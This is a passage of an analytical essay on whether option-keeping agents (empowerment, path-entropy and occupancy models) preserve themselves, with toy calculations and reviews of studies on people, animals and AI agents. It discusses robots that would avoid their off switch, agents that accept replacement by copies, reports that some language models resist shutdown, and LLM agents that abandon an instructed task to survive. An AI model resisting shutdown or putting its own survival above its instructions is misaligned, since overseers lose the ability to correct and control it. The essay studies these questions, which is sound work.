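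Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues took the body of their four-legged robot from a public software library, so they did not design its joints or basic sensors to suit their theory. They still chose its energy store and placed the food in one of the experiments, and they did not test the theory by predicting the behaviour of an animal or an independently designed agent.

If one fixed rule predicted animals' behavior in many unfamiliar environments better than its rivals did, that would be strong evidence that a general interest in options drives the behavior. But if researchers had to reclassify the hundred buttons as one action after watching an animal ignore them, the explanation would come from the new description, and the formula would add little.

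## Whether looking further ahead makes an agent preserve itself

An agent that values having many possible futures seems to have a reason to avoid death, because death ends them all. The further ahead it looks, the more it should see to lose and the more care it should take to survive. Salge and colleagues treat the loss of all empowerment as equivalent to death, and write that maximising empowerment provides "a natural drive for death aversion". Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues make a similar claim for their occupancy agents. We can check both claims in a small imaginary world where the published formulas give exact answers.

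### Two rooms and a trap

An agent lives in two safe rooms. At each step it can stay where it is, switch to the other room or enter a trap. The trap has five exits, and the agent has to take one on its next step. Each exit leads to a different dead end, which the agent can never leave. Its moves never fail.

Suppose the agent counts the paths available from each place and goes where there are most. This is causal path entropy in its simplest form, with all paths equally likely. From the trap there are always five paths, because nothing more can happen after the agent has chosen an exit. From a safe room there are three one-step paths, two leading to a safe room and one to the trap. Each extra step in the horizon therefore doubles the number of paths from a safe room and adds the trap's five, which gives 2ᵀ⁺² − 5 paths for a horizon of T steps.

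The table also gives empowerment in bits, on the assumption that the agent can tell the dead ends apart.

| Horizon | Paths from a safe room | Paths from the trap | Empowerment in a safe room | Empowerment in the trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 3 | 5 | 1.58 | 2.32 |
| 2 steps | 11 | 5 | 3 | 2.32 |
| 3 steps | 27 | 5 | 3 | 2.32 |
| 10 steps | 4,091 | 5 | 3 | 2.32 |

An agent that counts only one step ahead walks into the trap, because five exits look better than three. In this example, counting two steps ahead is enough to keep it out.

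Of the 4,091 ten-step paths from a safe room, only five begin by entering the trap, but 2,555 end in a dead end. The agent therefore dies in most of the futures that make the safe room attractive. Yet it never enters the trap, because at every step it again finds that waiting leaves more paths open than entering.

### Deaths that count as options

The empowerment figures come from counting the end states the agent can tell apart. From a safe room, it can be in three places after one step. After two or more steps, it can be in either room, in the trap or in any of the dead ends. That makes eight places, five of them fatal, and gives an empowerment of 3 bits.

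An agent therefore prefers the safe room to the trap by 0.68 bits whether it looks two steps ahead or a million. The margin shrinks as the number of dead ends grows. If the trap had 100 exits, each to its own dead end, the margin would be only 0.04 bits. An agent that estimates its empowerment from a random sample of action sequences, as the block-building agents did, could easily miss a difference that small.

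If the agent can't tell the dead ends apart, the trap has an empowerment of zero, because every exit leads to the same sensation. A safe room has 1.58 bits at one step and 2 bits at two or more. Although the trap is as dangerous as before, even the most short-sighted agent now stays out of it.

The right version depends on what a dead end represents. A corpse has no working senses, so a modeller who means death literally should give all five dead ends the same sensor reading. But a robot might lie at the bottom of one of five pits with its camera still running. It can do nothing more, but it can see which pit its last choice of exit led to. The drive against death that Salge and colleagues describe works well once an agent has no influence left, but the trap is dangerous because the agent still has 2.32 bits of influence when it is already too late to escape.

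### How much foresight is enough

For the occupancy agent, the discount factor γ takes the place of a horizon. If only the entropy of its actions counts (α = 1, β = 0), a dead end is worth zero and the trap is worth ln 5. The value V of a safe room then solves

V = ln[ 2 exp(γV) + 5^γ ],

and the chance that the agent enters the trap at any given step is 5^γ / exp(V).

| Discount factor γ | Chance of entering the trap per step | Average number of steps before it does |
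|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 3 |
| 0.15 | 34% | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.4% | 250 |
| 0.99 | 4 × 10⁻³⁰ | 2.6 × 10²⁹ |

At γ = 0, the agent ignores the future and chooses among its three moves at random. A little foresight makes it very slightly worse off, because the agent then gives weight to the five exits but hardly any to what comes after them. As γ rises further, its protection from the trap grows quickly. If the agent moved once a second, γ = 0.99 would keep it out of the trap for roughly 600 billion times the age of the universe.

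The chance is never zero, however, because the exponential rule never excludes an available action. Suppose a finite world has a dead end that the agent can reach from every living state. Then, wherever the agent starts, it has at least a small chance q of dying within some fixed number of steps. Its chance of surviving k such periods is at most (1 − q)ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero as k grows, so it is certain to die eventually, though this may take an immensely long time. An agent could avoid this only in a world that has a region with no route to a dead end, and only by reaching that region.

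How much foresight an agent needs to avoid a deadly option also depends on how much variety that option offers first. Suppose the trap were instead a garden where the agent can choose among four moves at every step, but which floods after 20 steps and kills it. At γ = 0.9, entering the garden is worth 12.2 nats, while living endlessly in the two rooms, without the garden, is worth 6.9. The agent enters about 39 per cent of the time. At γ = 0.99, the garden is worth 25 nats and the rooms 69, and the agent's chance of entering is less than one in 10¹⁹. An agent that counts paths up to a fixed horizon needs 21 steps of foresight to stay out of the garden, compared with two for the trap. In general, it has to look beyond the point at which the deadly option stops offering variety.

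Looking further ahead helps only if the agent correctly predicts where its actions lead. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent computes its empowerment from its own model of the world, so a poor model can distort the result. If an agent believed that the trap's five exits led to five more gardens, looking further ahead would make the trap more attractive.

Avoiding death also isn't the same as wanting to be safe. Suppose the agent could brick up the entrance to the trap permanently. On every one of these measures it would lose by doing so:

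| | Entrance open | Entrance bricked up |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-step paths | 4,091 | 1,024 |
| Empowerment, two steps or more | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Occupancy value at γ = 0.9 | 6.97 nats | 6.93 nats |

The occupancy agent's preference is tiny, but it follows from a general result. In proving that their policy is optimal, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that removing actions never raises the value of a state. The option-keeping agents stay out of the trap but prefer to be able to enter it. An agent that cared only about survival would be indifferent if it had perfect control, but would fetch the bricks to close the entrance if there was any risk of stumbling through. An occupancy agent that might stumble could also have reason to close the entrance, but it would weigh the danger against the loss of an action.

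### An endless horizon

In a world where the agent can always return to a good position, the advantage of being in one doesn't grow with the horizon.

*Localization of maximal entropy random walk* (Burda, Duda and colleagues, 2008) works out what happens when all long paths count equally. It compares two walkers on a network of connected places. The ordinary walker picks each neighbouring place with equal probability. The "maximal entropy" walker picks its moves so that all paths of the same length between the same two places are equally likely. A later review, *The various facets of random walk entropy* (Burda, Duda and colleagues, 2010), describes the ordinary walker as maximising entropy locally and the maximal entropy walker as maximising it globally.

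The maximal entropy walker moves from place i to a connected place j with probability

P(i → j) = ψⱼ / (λψᵢ).

Here λ is the factor by which the number of paths grows with each extra step, once the paths are long. Over a long horizon T, the number of paths from place i is roughly proportional to ψᵢλᵀ, so places with a higher ψ have more paths leading from them. Dividing the count for place i by the count for place j cancels λᵀ, so the ratio settles at ψᵢ/ψⱼ as T grows.

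In a corridor, ψ follows a sine curve that falls to zero just beyond each end. For the five-cell corridor it is 0.5, 0.87, 1, 0.87 and 0.5, so the centre's advantage over either end levels off at twice as many paths, or one bit. In a corridor of 100 cells, it levels off at about 32 times as many, or 5 bits. The limit can be large in a large world, but it is finite, so a force towards higher path entropy would not become overwhelming just because the horizon was endless.

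The walker's movements change more than this might suggest. In an end cell of the five-cell corridor, the ordinary walker moves inwards half the time and the maximal entropy walker 63 per cent of the time. In the long run, the maximal entropy walker spends a third of its time in the centre and a twelfth in each end cell. Burda and colleagues found a stronger effect on a square grid of 40 by 40 points with a few links removed at random. The ordinary walker spends three-quarters as much time at a point missing one link as at an intact point. With enough missing links, the maximal entropy walker ends up in the largest roughly circular region with no missing links, though it may first linger in a smaller such region before moving to a larger one.

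Counting paths in a world without dangers can lead an agent to the same places as trying to avoid death in a dangerous world. For a ladder-shaped network with missing rungs, Burda and colleagues show that the equation for ψ is formally the same as one for a particle that wanders among traps, with the missing rungs as the traps. In the simpler case of the corridor, the path counts were the same whether the walls blocked the walker or absorbed it. So if the walls absorb, a random walker that starts at the centre is twice as likely to survive over a long horizon as one that starts at an end.

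All this requires that every place be reachable from every other. *Maximal entropy random walks and central Markov chains* (2025) makes a similar assumption to derive a steady rate of entropy production. The trap violates this assumption. The number of paths from a safe room roughly doubles with each extra step, while the number from the trap stays at five. The difference in bits therefore grows without limit. After T steps it is about T − 0.32 bits, which is 9.7 bits at ten steps and 99.7 bits at a hundred.

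So an endless horizon makes an agent extremely careful about an irreversible step that permanently slows the growth of its paths, but not about irreversible steps in general. Suppose a one-way door led from the two rooms, without the trap, to three connected rooms, where the agent had three choices at each step. If the door was about to close for good, a path-counting agent would go through, because it would have 3ᵀ paths beyond the door and only 2ᵀ if it stayed. The further it looked, the more it would gain. If the number of paths grew at the same rate on both sides of the closing door, the difference between going and staying would remain bounded. And if the door to the three rooms stayed open, the agent would be indifferent, since it could still go through later and its total would also be 3ᵀ.

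As γ approaches 1, the occupancy agent behaves in the same way, and in a world without chance its rule becomes the maximal entropy random walk. For the trap world, λ is 2, and ψ is 1 in each safe room and 0 in the trap. The agent therefore never enters the trap in the limit, though it sometimes does for any γ below 1.

The unlimited growth also depends on the agent's ability to steer. If a walker in the safe rooms picks one of the three moves at random at each step, it enters the trap after three steps on average. Its path entropy levels off at 7.08 bits, because eventually it is almost certainly dead. Its advantage over a walker already in the trap never exceeds 4.76 bits. This matters for the version of the theory in which the variety comes from random kicks. A system that only drifts is unlikely to survive into the distant future, so looking further ahead makes little difference.

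### What exactly survives

Nothing could die in Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations. The discs couldn't break, run out of energy or wear out, and a pole that fell could swing up again. Holding the pole upright preserved an arrangement of parts, but the pole's existence was never at risk.

The path entropy that drives the discs is also a property of the whole system, so the force could preserve the system's variety at the expense of one disc. Suppose that crushing one disc would free two others. If the freed discs added more paths than the crushed one had contributed, the force would push towards the crushing.

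Copying raises the same problem for a single agent. Imagine that the agent in the two rooms, with the trap bricked up, finds a machine that destroys it and starts two exact copies. Each copy gets two rooms of its own. What the agent should do depends on whose paths it counts:

| Whose paths count | Ten-step paths without the machine | Ten-step paths after using it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original's | 1,024 | 1 |
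| One copy's, as the original's continuation | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Both copies' together | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

Neither the formulas nor longer foresight can settle what counts as the agent, because the modeller decides which states and actions are the agent's before applying the formulas. Each extra step of foresight adds one bit to the loss in the first row and one bit to the gain in the last row, so looking further ahead strengthens the agent's drive to protect whatever the modeller has counted as the agent.

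A successor can differ from the original agent. If a repair shop could rebuild the occupancy agent to have three free moves per step instead of two, its value at γ = 0.9 would rise from 6.93 to 10.99 nats. Most people would hesitate if the rebuilding erased their memories, but the agent would accept it, provided that the result still counted as the same agent and didn't need memory to move about. It would refuse to become a machine that repeated one fixed routine, however durable, because a fixed routine has no action entropy. Empowerment depends on whose sensors register the result. If the agent can choose which of eight successors will replace it, it has 3 bits of empowerment if the successor's sensations count as its own, and none otherwise.

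The rival accounts define what must survive differently, without counting options. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of π would lose nothing by stopping if a copy carried on equally well, and the results on POWER and shutdown don't imply that it should prefer one machine over the other. In the autopoietic account, an organism maintains one continuing process, so a replica wouldn't keep it alive.

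### Replacing Asimov's third law

Engineers might prefer to give a robot an explicit rule to preserve itself. Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) quotes the best-known one, the last of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which requires a robot to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the first two laws. Those two forbid it to harm people and require it to obey them, and Asimov's stories are largely about loopholes in the laws.

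*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) suggests using empowerment instead of such rules. The robot's own empowerment would replace the rule on self-protection. The same measure, applied to its human partner and to how the robot responds to the human's actions, would replace the other laws. Salge and Polani argue that the robot wouldn't need to explicitly understand human language and conventions, and that the approach would suit many kinds of bodies. In Neuroscience News' *Empowering Robots for Ethical Behavior*, Salge says that people don't want robots to protect them oppressively against every possible harm, and that he would rather have robots maintain people's empowerment.

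For self-protection, empowerment has an advantage over Asimov's third law. A robot that loses a wheel or gets locked in a cupboard still exists, so the third law gives it little guidance. Its empowerment falls in both cases, so it has a reason to avoid them and to get out of the cupboard, without the designer having to list every kind of damage.

The trap world suggests how the substitute might fail. A robot that looks only one step ahead could enter a place with many exits but no way back. A robot whose sensors can tell its different wrecked states apart could count each one as an option. It would also rather leave a dangerous entrance open than close it. The safety case would therefore have to cover how many steps the robot looks ahead and which sensors it has, but these problems are not a reason to abandon the idea.

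Combining the measures is harder because, unlike Asimov's laws, which put the robot's survival last, they have no built-in ranking. Somebody has to decide how much of the robot's empowerment to give up for one bit of the human's. For example, switching the robot off removes its empowerment while it is off, so a robot that protected only its own empowerment would avoid the switch. Protecting the human's empowerment is a reason to leave the switch working, since it gives the human one more thing they can bring about. Salge and Polani support the proposal with proof-of-principle scenarios, which show that robots can act on it in simple cases but not how such conflicts would turn out in a more complex setting, such as a busy kitchen.

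### Three theories in one small world

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote put an occupancy agent, an active inference agent and an empowerment agent in the same 5-by-5 grid world, where all of them could starve. Two opposite corners contain food sources. Each step uses one unit of energy, a meal adds 15, and the agent can store up to 30. At every step, a full source has a 20 per cent chance of emptying, and an empty one has a 20 per cent chance of refilling. The agent can see whether a source is full only while standing on it, so elsewhere it has to act on its beliefs.

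The occupancy and active inference agents both used a discount factor of 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps. The empowerment agent looked five steps ahead. The two sources are eight moves apart, so an empowerment agent standing on one could not take the other into account. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote decided against a ten-step horizon because of the computation required. With five actions, ten steps give nearly 10 million action sequences per state, compared with 3,125 for five steps.

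The active inference agent has a setting, d, that controls how reliably it takes the action it rates best. At d = 0.5, it acted quite randomly and lived for about 540 steps on average. At d = 10, it almost always took its top-rated action and lived for about 4,900 steps, but it spent 99.8 per cent of its time on one food source and typically visited only six squares. The spread of its visits over the grid fell from 2.7 nats at the lower setting to 0.7 at the higher one, which is like going from 15 equally used squares to two.

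Foresight can't explain this ninefold difference, because γ was the same throughout. The agents differed in how consistently they acted on what they foresaw.

The environment also limits how long an agent can survive, however far ahead it looks. Suppose an agent never leaves a food source and begins every shortage with a full store. Shortages start about every ten steps, and about one in 650 lasts the 30 steps it takes to starve, so this agent would live about 6,500 steps on average. The most reliable active inference agent came fairly close to this.

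The occupancy agent lived about as long as the active inference agent did at d = 0.8, so it was far from the longest-lived. But it did much more with its time:

| | Occupancy agent | Active inference agent, d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between the food sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

The occupancy agent's choices varied most when it had plenty of energy. When its energy fell below about 15 units, half of what it could store, it headed for food much more directly. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that the occupancy agent combines exploration with survival, while the active inference agent has to trade one for the other. The comparison at equal lifespans supports this, at least for this grid. The empowerment agent went to one food source and explored a little around it, which they consider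 similar to what the active inference agent did. Its short horizon may explain this behaviour, so the result is weak evidence about empowerment with longer foresight.

An agent that survives in order to keep moving takes risks that an agent with a strong preference for staying alive would avoid. This fits the trap world, where the occupancy agent avoids death only to the extent that dying would reduce the variety of its behavior. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote kept each agent's horizon fixed, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent looks further ahead.

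### An experiment that could settle the matter

A test of whether looking further ahead makes an agent preserve itself should change only the horizon, which is difficult with an occupancy agent. Raising γ makes the agent look further ahead, but it also enlarges the differences in value between actions, so the exponential rule makes its choices less random. Both effects keep it out of the trap, and the active inference results show that choosing more consistently can by itself greatly lengthen an agent's life. To separate the two effects, researchers could have every agent take the action it rates best, except for a fixed share of random moves, then vary the horizon from one step to several hundred and record how long each agent lives.

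The agents would need bodies that could fail. Damage to a motor or sensor would disable that part, instead of a rule removing all actions when an energy counter reaches zero. Each agent would learn from experience what its actions did. Comparing these agents with one rewarded only for survival, with the same body, horizon and share of random moves, would show how much of their caution comes from foresight in general and how much from their interest in keeping options open.

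The worlds should include one where the agent can undo every mistake, so that longer foresight shouldn't produce ever stronger preferences between places. Others should contain traps that stay attractive for 1, 5 and 20 steps. If the calculations above are right, agents that count paths should start to avoid these traps at horizons of 2, 6 and 21 steps respectively. The behaviour of empowerment agents should depend strongly on whether they can tell their wrecks apart. The researchers should also give every agent bricks to block the trap's entrance, since an agent that wants to survive has reason to use them if its random moves could carry it inside.

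The last trial would use the copying machine. The researchers would first have to specify which signals each agent treats as its own, and keep that fixed when a copy starts up. If agents with longer horizons avoided the machine more strongly, the effect of foresight would be to preserve the individual agent. If they instead gave up their bodies more readily, the effect would be to preserve the supply of options, whoever had them.

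## Whether people, animals and trained systems keep options open

The simulated agents kept their options open because their programmers had designed them to increase some measure of options. Nobody programmed people or pigeons that way, so their behaviour is better evidence about whether a drive for options exists, but it is also harder to interpret. Someone who keeps an option open may be curious about it, expect to benefit from it, or be following a habit that is usually beneficial.

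### A game with nothing to win

In the online game Little Alchemy 2, players start with earth, fire, water and air and combine them in pairs to make new elements. Fire and earth make lava, lava and sea make primordial soup, and further steps lead to life and humans. Players never lose an element. The game contains 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything. The game gives no reward, yet some people have tried more than 10,000 combinations.

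Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, analysed about 4.7 million combinations tried by 29,493 players. They called an element empowering if it could lead to many others. "Human" can lead to 83 other elements, while "alien" leads only to "UFO". This measure counts possible products only one step ahead, so it is much simpler than channel capacity, and it includes products that need ingredients the player doesn't have yet.

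Players can't see these numbers and have to guess from what they know about the world. To imitate such guesses, Brändle and colleagues trained two neural networks on parts of the game, using word meanings learned from Wikipedia. One network predicted whether a pair would produce anything, and the other predicted what it would produce. The value of a pair was then

P(success) × Σ P(element e results) × (number of elements that e can lead to).

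The researchers compared each pair of elements a player tried with a random pair the player could have tried instead. Players tended to choose pairs with a higher empowerment value (regression coefficient 0.38) and pairs whose elements they had rarely used (0.22). They were also more likely to keep playing after making elements with many uses.

A player who only wanted to make *something* would produce part of this pattern, because a pair that makes nothing adds no new options. Brändle and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison, matching successful pairs only with successful pairs and failures only with failures. Empowerment still predicted the choices, but with a coefficient of only 0.08. This coefficient isn't strictly comparable with the first, because it was based on the game's true combinations instead of the networks' guesses. Still, the wish to succeed probably explains a good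 part of the original result. Players also tended strongly to reuse whatever they had just used, partly because the game leaves failed ingredients in the play area, but allowing for this habit hardly changed the effect of empowerment.

In another experiment, 97 people played a smaller version of the game and 98 played a version with the same rules but scrambled pictures and nonsense names such as "Vode" and "Flut". Empowerment predicted choices in the first group (0.30) but not in the second (−0.05), and Brändle and colleagues conclude that removing the meanings eliminated the drive. The second group could equally have kept the drive but been unable to act on it, because they could not tell what the items were useful for. The rules alone cannot explain the pattern, because they were the same for both groups.

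The harder problem is that players never have to give anything up to keep an option. No element is ever lost, and a player who wants to complete the collection should prefer elements with many uses, as would an agent that values options for their own sake. Brändle and colleagues accept that other motives could explain the data, such as wanting to learn how the game works or setting oneself the goal of making a solar cell or chicken soup. The study is good evidence that people can foresee which things will lead to more things, and that they use this foresight without being paid to, but it does not show whether they want the options themselves or what the options lead to.

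*Uncertainty-driven little alchemists* reports that children playing the same kind of game relied less on empowerment and more on uncertainty than adults did, and that the gap narrowed with age. In a follow-up experiment, the difference came from strategy rather than knowledge of which items combine. This is only weak evidence that people learn to prefer having options. A preference as basic as hunger might be expected to appear early, but some built-in tendencies appear late.

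### Paying to keep doors open

In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) had people play a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. A click inside a room earned a few cents, drawn at random from that room's range of payoffs. A click on another door moved the player to that room and earned nothing. In one version, the doors stayed as they were. In the other, every click shrank the doors to the other two rooms by a fifteenth of their original width, and a door that the player ignored for 15 clicks vanished for good. A single click on a shrinking door restored it, so players had to give up some earnings to keep all three rooms available.

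In the first experiment, 157 people had 100 clicks each, and all three rooms paid 3 cents a click on average. Players switched rooms 7.5 times when the doors were permanent and 16.7 times when they could vanish. A player could keep all three doors until the end with about 14 switches, by moving to the next room every seven clicks and so returning to each door just before it vanished. Switching cost players 8 per cent of their possible earnings with permanent doors and 14 per cent with vanishing ones, compared with staying in one room throughout.

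Some of this switching was sensible, because the players didn't know that the rooms were equally good. In the second experiment, with 105 people and 50 clicks each, some players had a full practice game first, and others saw the three ranges of payoffs and learned that the averages were the same. The threat of losing a door still made people in every group switch more. With permanent doors, players stopped visiting one of the rooms after about 10 clicks on average. With vanishing doors, they kept going back to all three until about click 27. Curiosity doesn't easily explain the extra visits. If 10 clicks are enough for most people to lose interest in a room, a shrinking door doesn't give them more to learn about it.

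In a third experiment, half of the 86 participants paid a fee of 3 cents per switch. The fee reduced switching somewhat, but people still switched more when doors could vanish (13.3 times on average) than when doors were permanent (5.4 times). Shin and Ariely say the fee doubled the cost of a switch, but the payoffs they list for this experiment average 10 cents a click, which would mean the fee raised the cost by less than a third.

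The fourth experiment directly tested players' motive for keeping doors open. When a door vanished, some of the 91 players could click on a small box in its place to restore the door and enter the room. When the box was free to use, every room was always one click away, as with permanent doors. Players could therefore reach the same number of futures in both versions, so an agent that cared only about its options would have played both the same way.

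| Doors | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| Permanent | 6.1 |
| Vanish for good | 12.8 |
| Vanish, free to bring back | 10.4 |
| Vanish, 6 cents to bring back | 13.0 |
| Vanish, 30 cents to bring back | 12.1 |

People who could bring doors back for free switched significantly more than people with permanent doors, and not significantly less than people whose doors vanished for good. Shin and Ariely conclude that their players disliked seeing an option disappear more than they valued flexibility. With about 18 people in each group, the experiment can't exclude a small taste for flexibility. Still, it tests a drive to keep options open against a dislike of losing them, and the dislike of loss explains the results better. The result also fits poorly with the view that people keep options only as means to their goals, because the players gave up money to prevent a loss they could have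 reversed for free.

### When one room is better

The rooms in most of these experiments were equally good, so the players had no particular reason to settle in one. In *When to Walk Away*, Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009) tested 32 people on a version with nine doors and 300 clicks. For half of them, every room gave an average of 3 points a click. For the others, three rooms gave 1 point, three gave 3 and three gave 5.

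When the doors could vanish and the rooms were equally good, players typically still had four to six doors at the end. Even in the last ten clicks, they used about four to move between rooms, although they had almost no time left to benefit. When the rooms differed in value, players typically kept only one to three doors. Ejova and colleagues had expected that people would give up more easily when there were too many doors to keep open, but the number of doors alone made little difference.

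People here seem to treat options as means, keeping them while they might be useful and dropping them once something better is available. However, someone with a modest taste for options for their own sake would behave in much the same way, because keeping options open also means giving up more points when a room yields more. Leaving a room and coming back uses two clicks, which are worth 6 points if the room yields 3 points a click and 10 points if it yields 5. The experiment therefore limits how strong a drive for options could be in this game, but doesn't show that there is none. Each condition also had only eight people, and they differed a lot, with some settling in one room early and others moving for most of the game.

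### The pleasure of choosing

Other experiments have tested whether people like having a choice at all. In *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, Leotti and Delgado (2011) showed people signals indicating whether they would soon choose for themselves or have to accept what they were given. People preferred the signals that promised a choice, even though the money at stake was the same either way. Brain scans also showed more activity in the ventral striatum, a region that responds when people expect money or food, while people waited to choose.

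*The Intrinsic Value of Choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) describes an experiment in which participants could make a simple decision themselves or delegate it. They paid to keep control more often than they should have if they had wanted only to maximise their winnings and minimise their losses, and overconfidence did not explain this.

These results fit empowerment and occupancy theories better than causal entropic forces. Delegating a decision doesn't necessarily narrow the range of possible futures, so a force towards more varied futures wouldn't lead a person to avoid it. But delegating does break the connection between the person's actions and the outcome, which lowers their empowerment. It also leaves them with one less thing to do, which is a loss for an occupancy agent. So if these experiments reveal a drive, it is a drive for control or activity, not just for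 many possible futures.

These results may reflect learning rather than a built-in drive. Most people have learned that they do better when they choose for themselves, so a signal that promises a choice could have become pleasant in the same way as the sight of a banknote. Activity in the ventral striatum doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because it occurs with both learned and natural rewards.

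A person could also come to overrate choice by mistake. Suppose two levers pay exactly the same, and someone's estimate of each is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. If they have to use a particular lever, the errors cancel out on average. If they can choose, they look forward to using the lever that seems better. At least one of the two estimates is too high three times in four, so on average the choice seems better than it is by

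¾ × 1 − ¼ × 1 = ½ point.

This error should disappear as the person learns exactly what the levers pay, whereas a real taste for choosing should remain.

Research on choice overload suggests that people don't always favor having more options. In 2000, the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported that shoppers were much more likely to buy jam after stopping at a table with 6 varieties than after stopping at one with 24. This is weaker evidence against option-keeping than it seems, because a shopper who leaves without jam still has her money and can spend it on anything. Their experiment with chocolates is harder to explain this way, because people who picked one from 30 were less satisfied with it than people who picked one from 6. But the effect is not reliable. When Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined the results of 50 experiments in 2010, the average effect of a larger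 selection was close to zero. Large selections seem to put people off in some circumstances, perhaps because comparing the items takes effort, and attract them in others.

### Pigeons and mice

Shin and Ariely cite a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Charles Catania as evidence that even pigeons desire flexibility. Catania's pigeons pecked for access to one of two situations and preferred the one with a choice of keys to the one with a single key, although the food was the same. But they may simply have liked seeing more lit keys. In 1980, Catania and Terje Sagvolden reported a version in which both situations had four lit keys. In one, three keys could produce grain, and in the other, only one could. The pigeons still preferred the situation with three working keys.

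The three working keys resemble the hundred buttons that ring the same bell, so a hungry occupancy agent would share this preference, while an agent that maximised empowerment might not. But neither theory is needed to explain the preference. In the wild, a second source of food is insurance against losing the first, and a pigeon cannot know that a laboratory key will never fail. A pigeon is also more likely to have a working key close to its beak when there are three. Researchers could test the insurance explanation by training pigeons for a long time on keys that never fail and checking whether the preference fades.

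Mice and rats are harder for the theories to explain. A mouse in an empty arena usually spends most of its time close to the walls, whereas Wissner-Gross and Freer's particle moves to the centre of its box, and an occupancy agent in the four rooms has more actions available in the open than beside a wall. Staying near the walls is so common that laboratories use it as a measure of anxiety, and drugs that reduce anxiety often bring the animals further into the middle.

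A defender of these theories could reply that the simulated box contained no predators. If a mouse might be eaten in the open, more of the paths that start at the wall continue for a long time, so counting paths would also predict that the mouse stays there. The cat-and-mouse simulation supports this reply, because it shows that an occupancy agent can learn that kind of caution. But the same formula then predicts either the centre or the wall, depending on what the modeller assumes the mouse expects. The idea that mice avoid places where their ancestors got eaten predicts the wall without counting the mouse's possible futures. So the arena doesn't refute the theories, but it supports the accounts that put survival first.

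### Following the majority

*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* derives a rule for animals in groups that biologists can compare with real behaviour. Richard Mann and Roman Garnett begin with a group that faces two doors. Behind one door are four further paths and behind the other is only one, and no member of the group knows which door is which. The model spreads the animals at random over the final paths, so each animal has a probability of ⅘ of being behind the richer door. In a group of eight, they all choose the same door with probability

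(⅘)⁸ + (⅕)⁸ ≈ 0.17,

compared with 0.008 if each animal had tossed a coin. Since none of them knows which door is better, they can produce this pattern only by taking account of one another's choices.

In the general model, the number of paths behind each door is itself uncertain. If neither door is likely to lead to a complete dead end, and A animals have already gone left and B have gone right, the next one goes left with probability

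(A + 1)/(A + B + 2).

For example, if five animals have gone left and one has gone right, the next goes left three times in four. The response depends on proportions, in line with Weber's law, a long-established finding about how people and animals perceive differences. Where dead ends are likely, the model predicts that animals will almost always follow the first to choose.

Mann and Garnett cite studies of insects, fish and people that found responses of roughly this form. In other studies, individuals followed a majority more sharply than the rule predicts. Mann and Garnett suggest that a single observed decision may consist of many small ones, which add up to a sharper response. They did not fit the model to new data, so this explanation remains untested.

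Even a perfect fit would be weak evidence of a drive to keep options open. The formula is the same as Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century estimate of how likely something is to happen again after happening A times out of A + B, given no prior knowledge of it. Animals that copy others because the others might know something could follow the same rule. Mann and Garnett themselves see no clear reason for an individual to "desire greater entropy over future paths". Their argument is about how an observer can predict a group, and does not settle what motivates its members.

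In *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, Chen and Prokopenko (2024) use a standard model of a magnet to compare empowerment with several other objectives for groups. They favour one that measures how much order a group gains for the energy it uses.

### Systems trained for other purposes

Artificial agents have an advantage over mice as research subjects, because researchers know what they trained the agents to do. In 2020, Brendon Matusch, Jimmy Ba and Danijar Hafner recorded how seven agents behaved in three Atari games and in Minecraft. They then scored each agent's behaviour on empowerment, on the variety of what the agent saw, and on how much it could learn about the game. All three scores were more closely related to how much the agent's play resembled human play than to how many points it won. The scores for variety and learning were also better guides to human-like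 play than the points were.

This suggests that people who play games are doing more than collecting points. But seven agents is a small sample, and the measures overlap because a player who explores widely tends to see more, learn more and find more to control. The agents were also far simpler than current systems, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

In 2025, Jinyeop Song, Jeff Gore and Max Kleiman-Weiner developed a way to estimate the empowerment of language models that act by writing commands and reading the results. The method uses records of the agents' behaviour, and they applied it to word games and web browsing. Agents with higher estimated empowerment also tended to do better at their tasks, which makes the estimate useful for evaluating agents without designing a test for every task. But an agent that is good at its task has to reach situations where its actions make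 a difference, so the correlation doesn't show that the agents seek empowerment. For example, a browsing agent that logs in successfully can then reach more pages, even if it logged in only to find one of them.

Evidence about avoiding death bears more directly on the question, since death removes every option. Also in 2025, Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami put language-model agents in a simulated world where they needed energy to survive. When the researchers told the agents to fetch treasure that lay beyond lethal poison, many gave up the task, and the share that complied fell from 100 per cent to 33 per cent in some cases. In other tests, researchers have reported that some language models resist being shut down.

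In the poison experiment, the agents gave up the treasure they had been told to get in order to survive, as they would if they had a drive to survive or to keep their options open. But the models had learned from human writing, in which people who see poison usually turn back. An agent might also have taken the instruction to mean that it should return with the treasure alive, as most people would. And training on tasks rewards a model for still being able to act when there is work left to do, which could produce a habit of self-protection without any interest in options themselves. Changing the wording would help separate these explanations. If agents stopped avoiding the poison when the story called it "a one-way exit" but described the same consequences, the associations of the word "poison" would be the better explanation.

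### Options that are costly, useless and unsurprising

Agents with goals are attracted to options that might help them, and curious agents are attracted to unfamiliar ones. To isolate a drive for options, researchers need to test whether agents will give something up to keep options that can't help with any goal and have nothing left to reveal. The door game could test this with small changes. One room would always give exactly 5 points a click and the other two exactly 1, players would know this, and neglected doors would vanish after 15 clicks.

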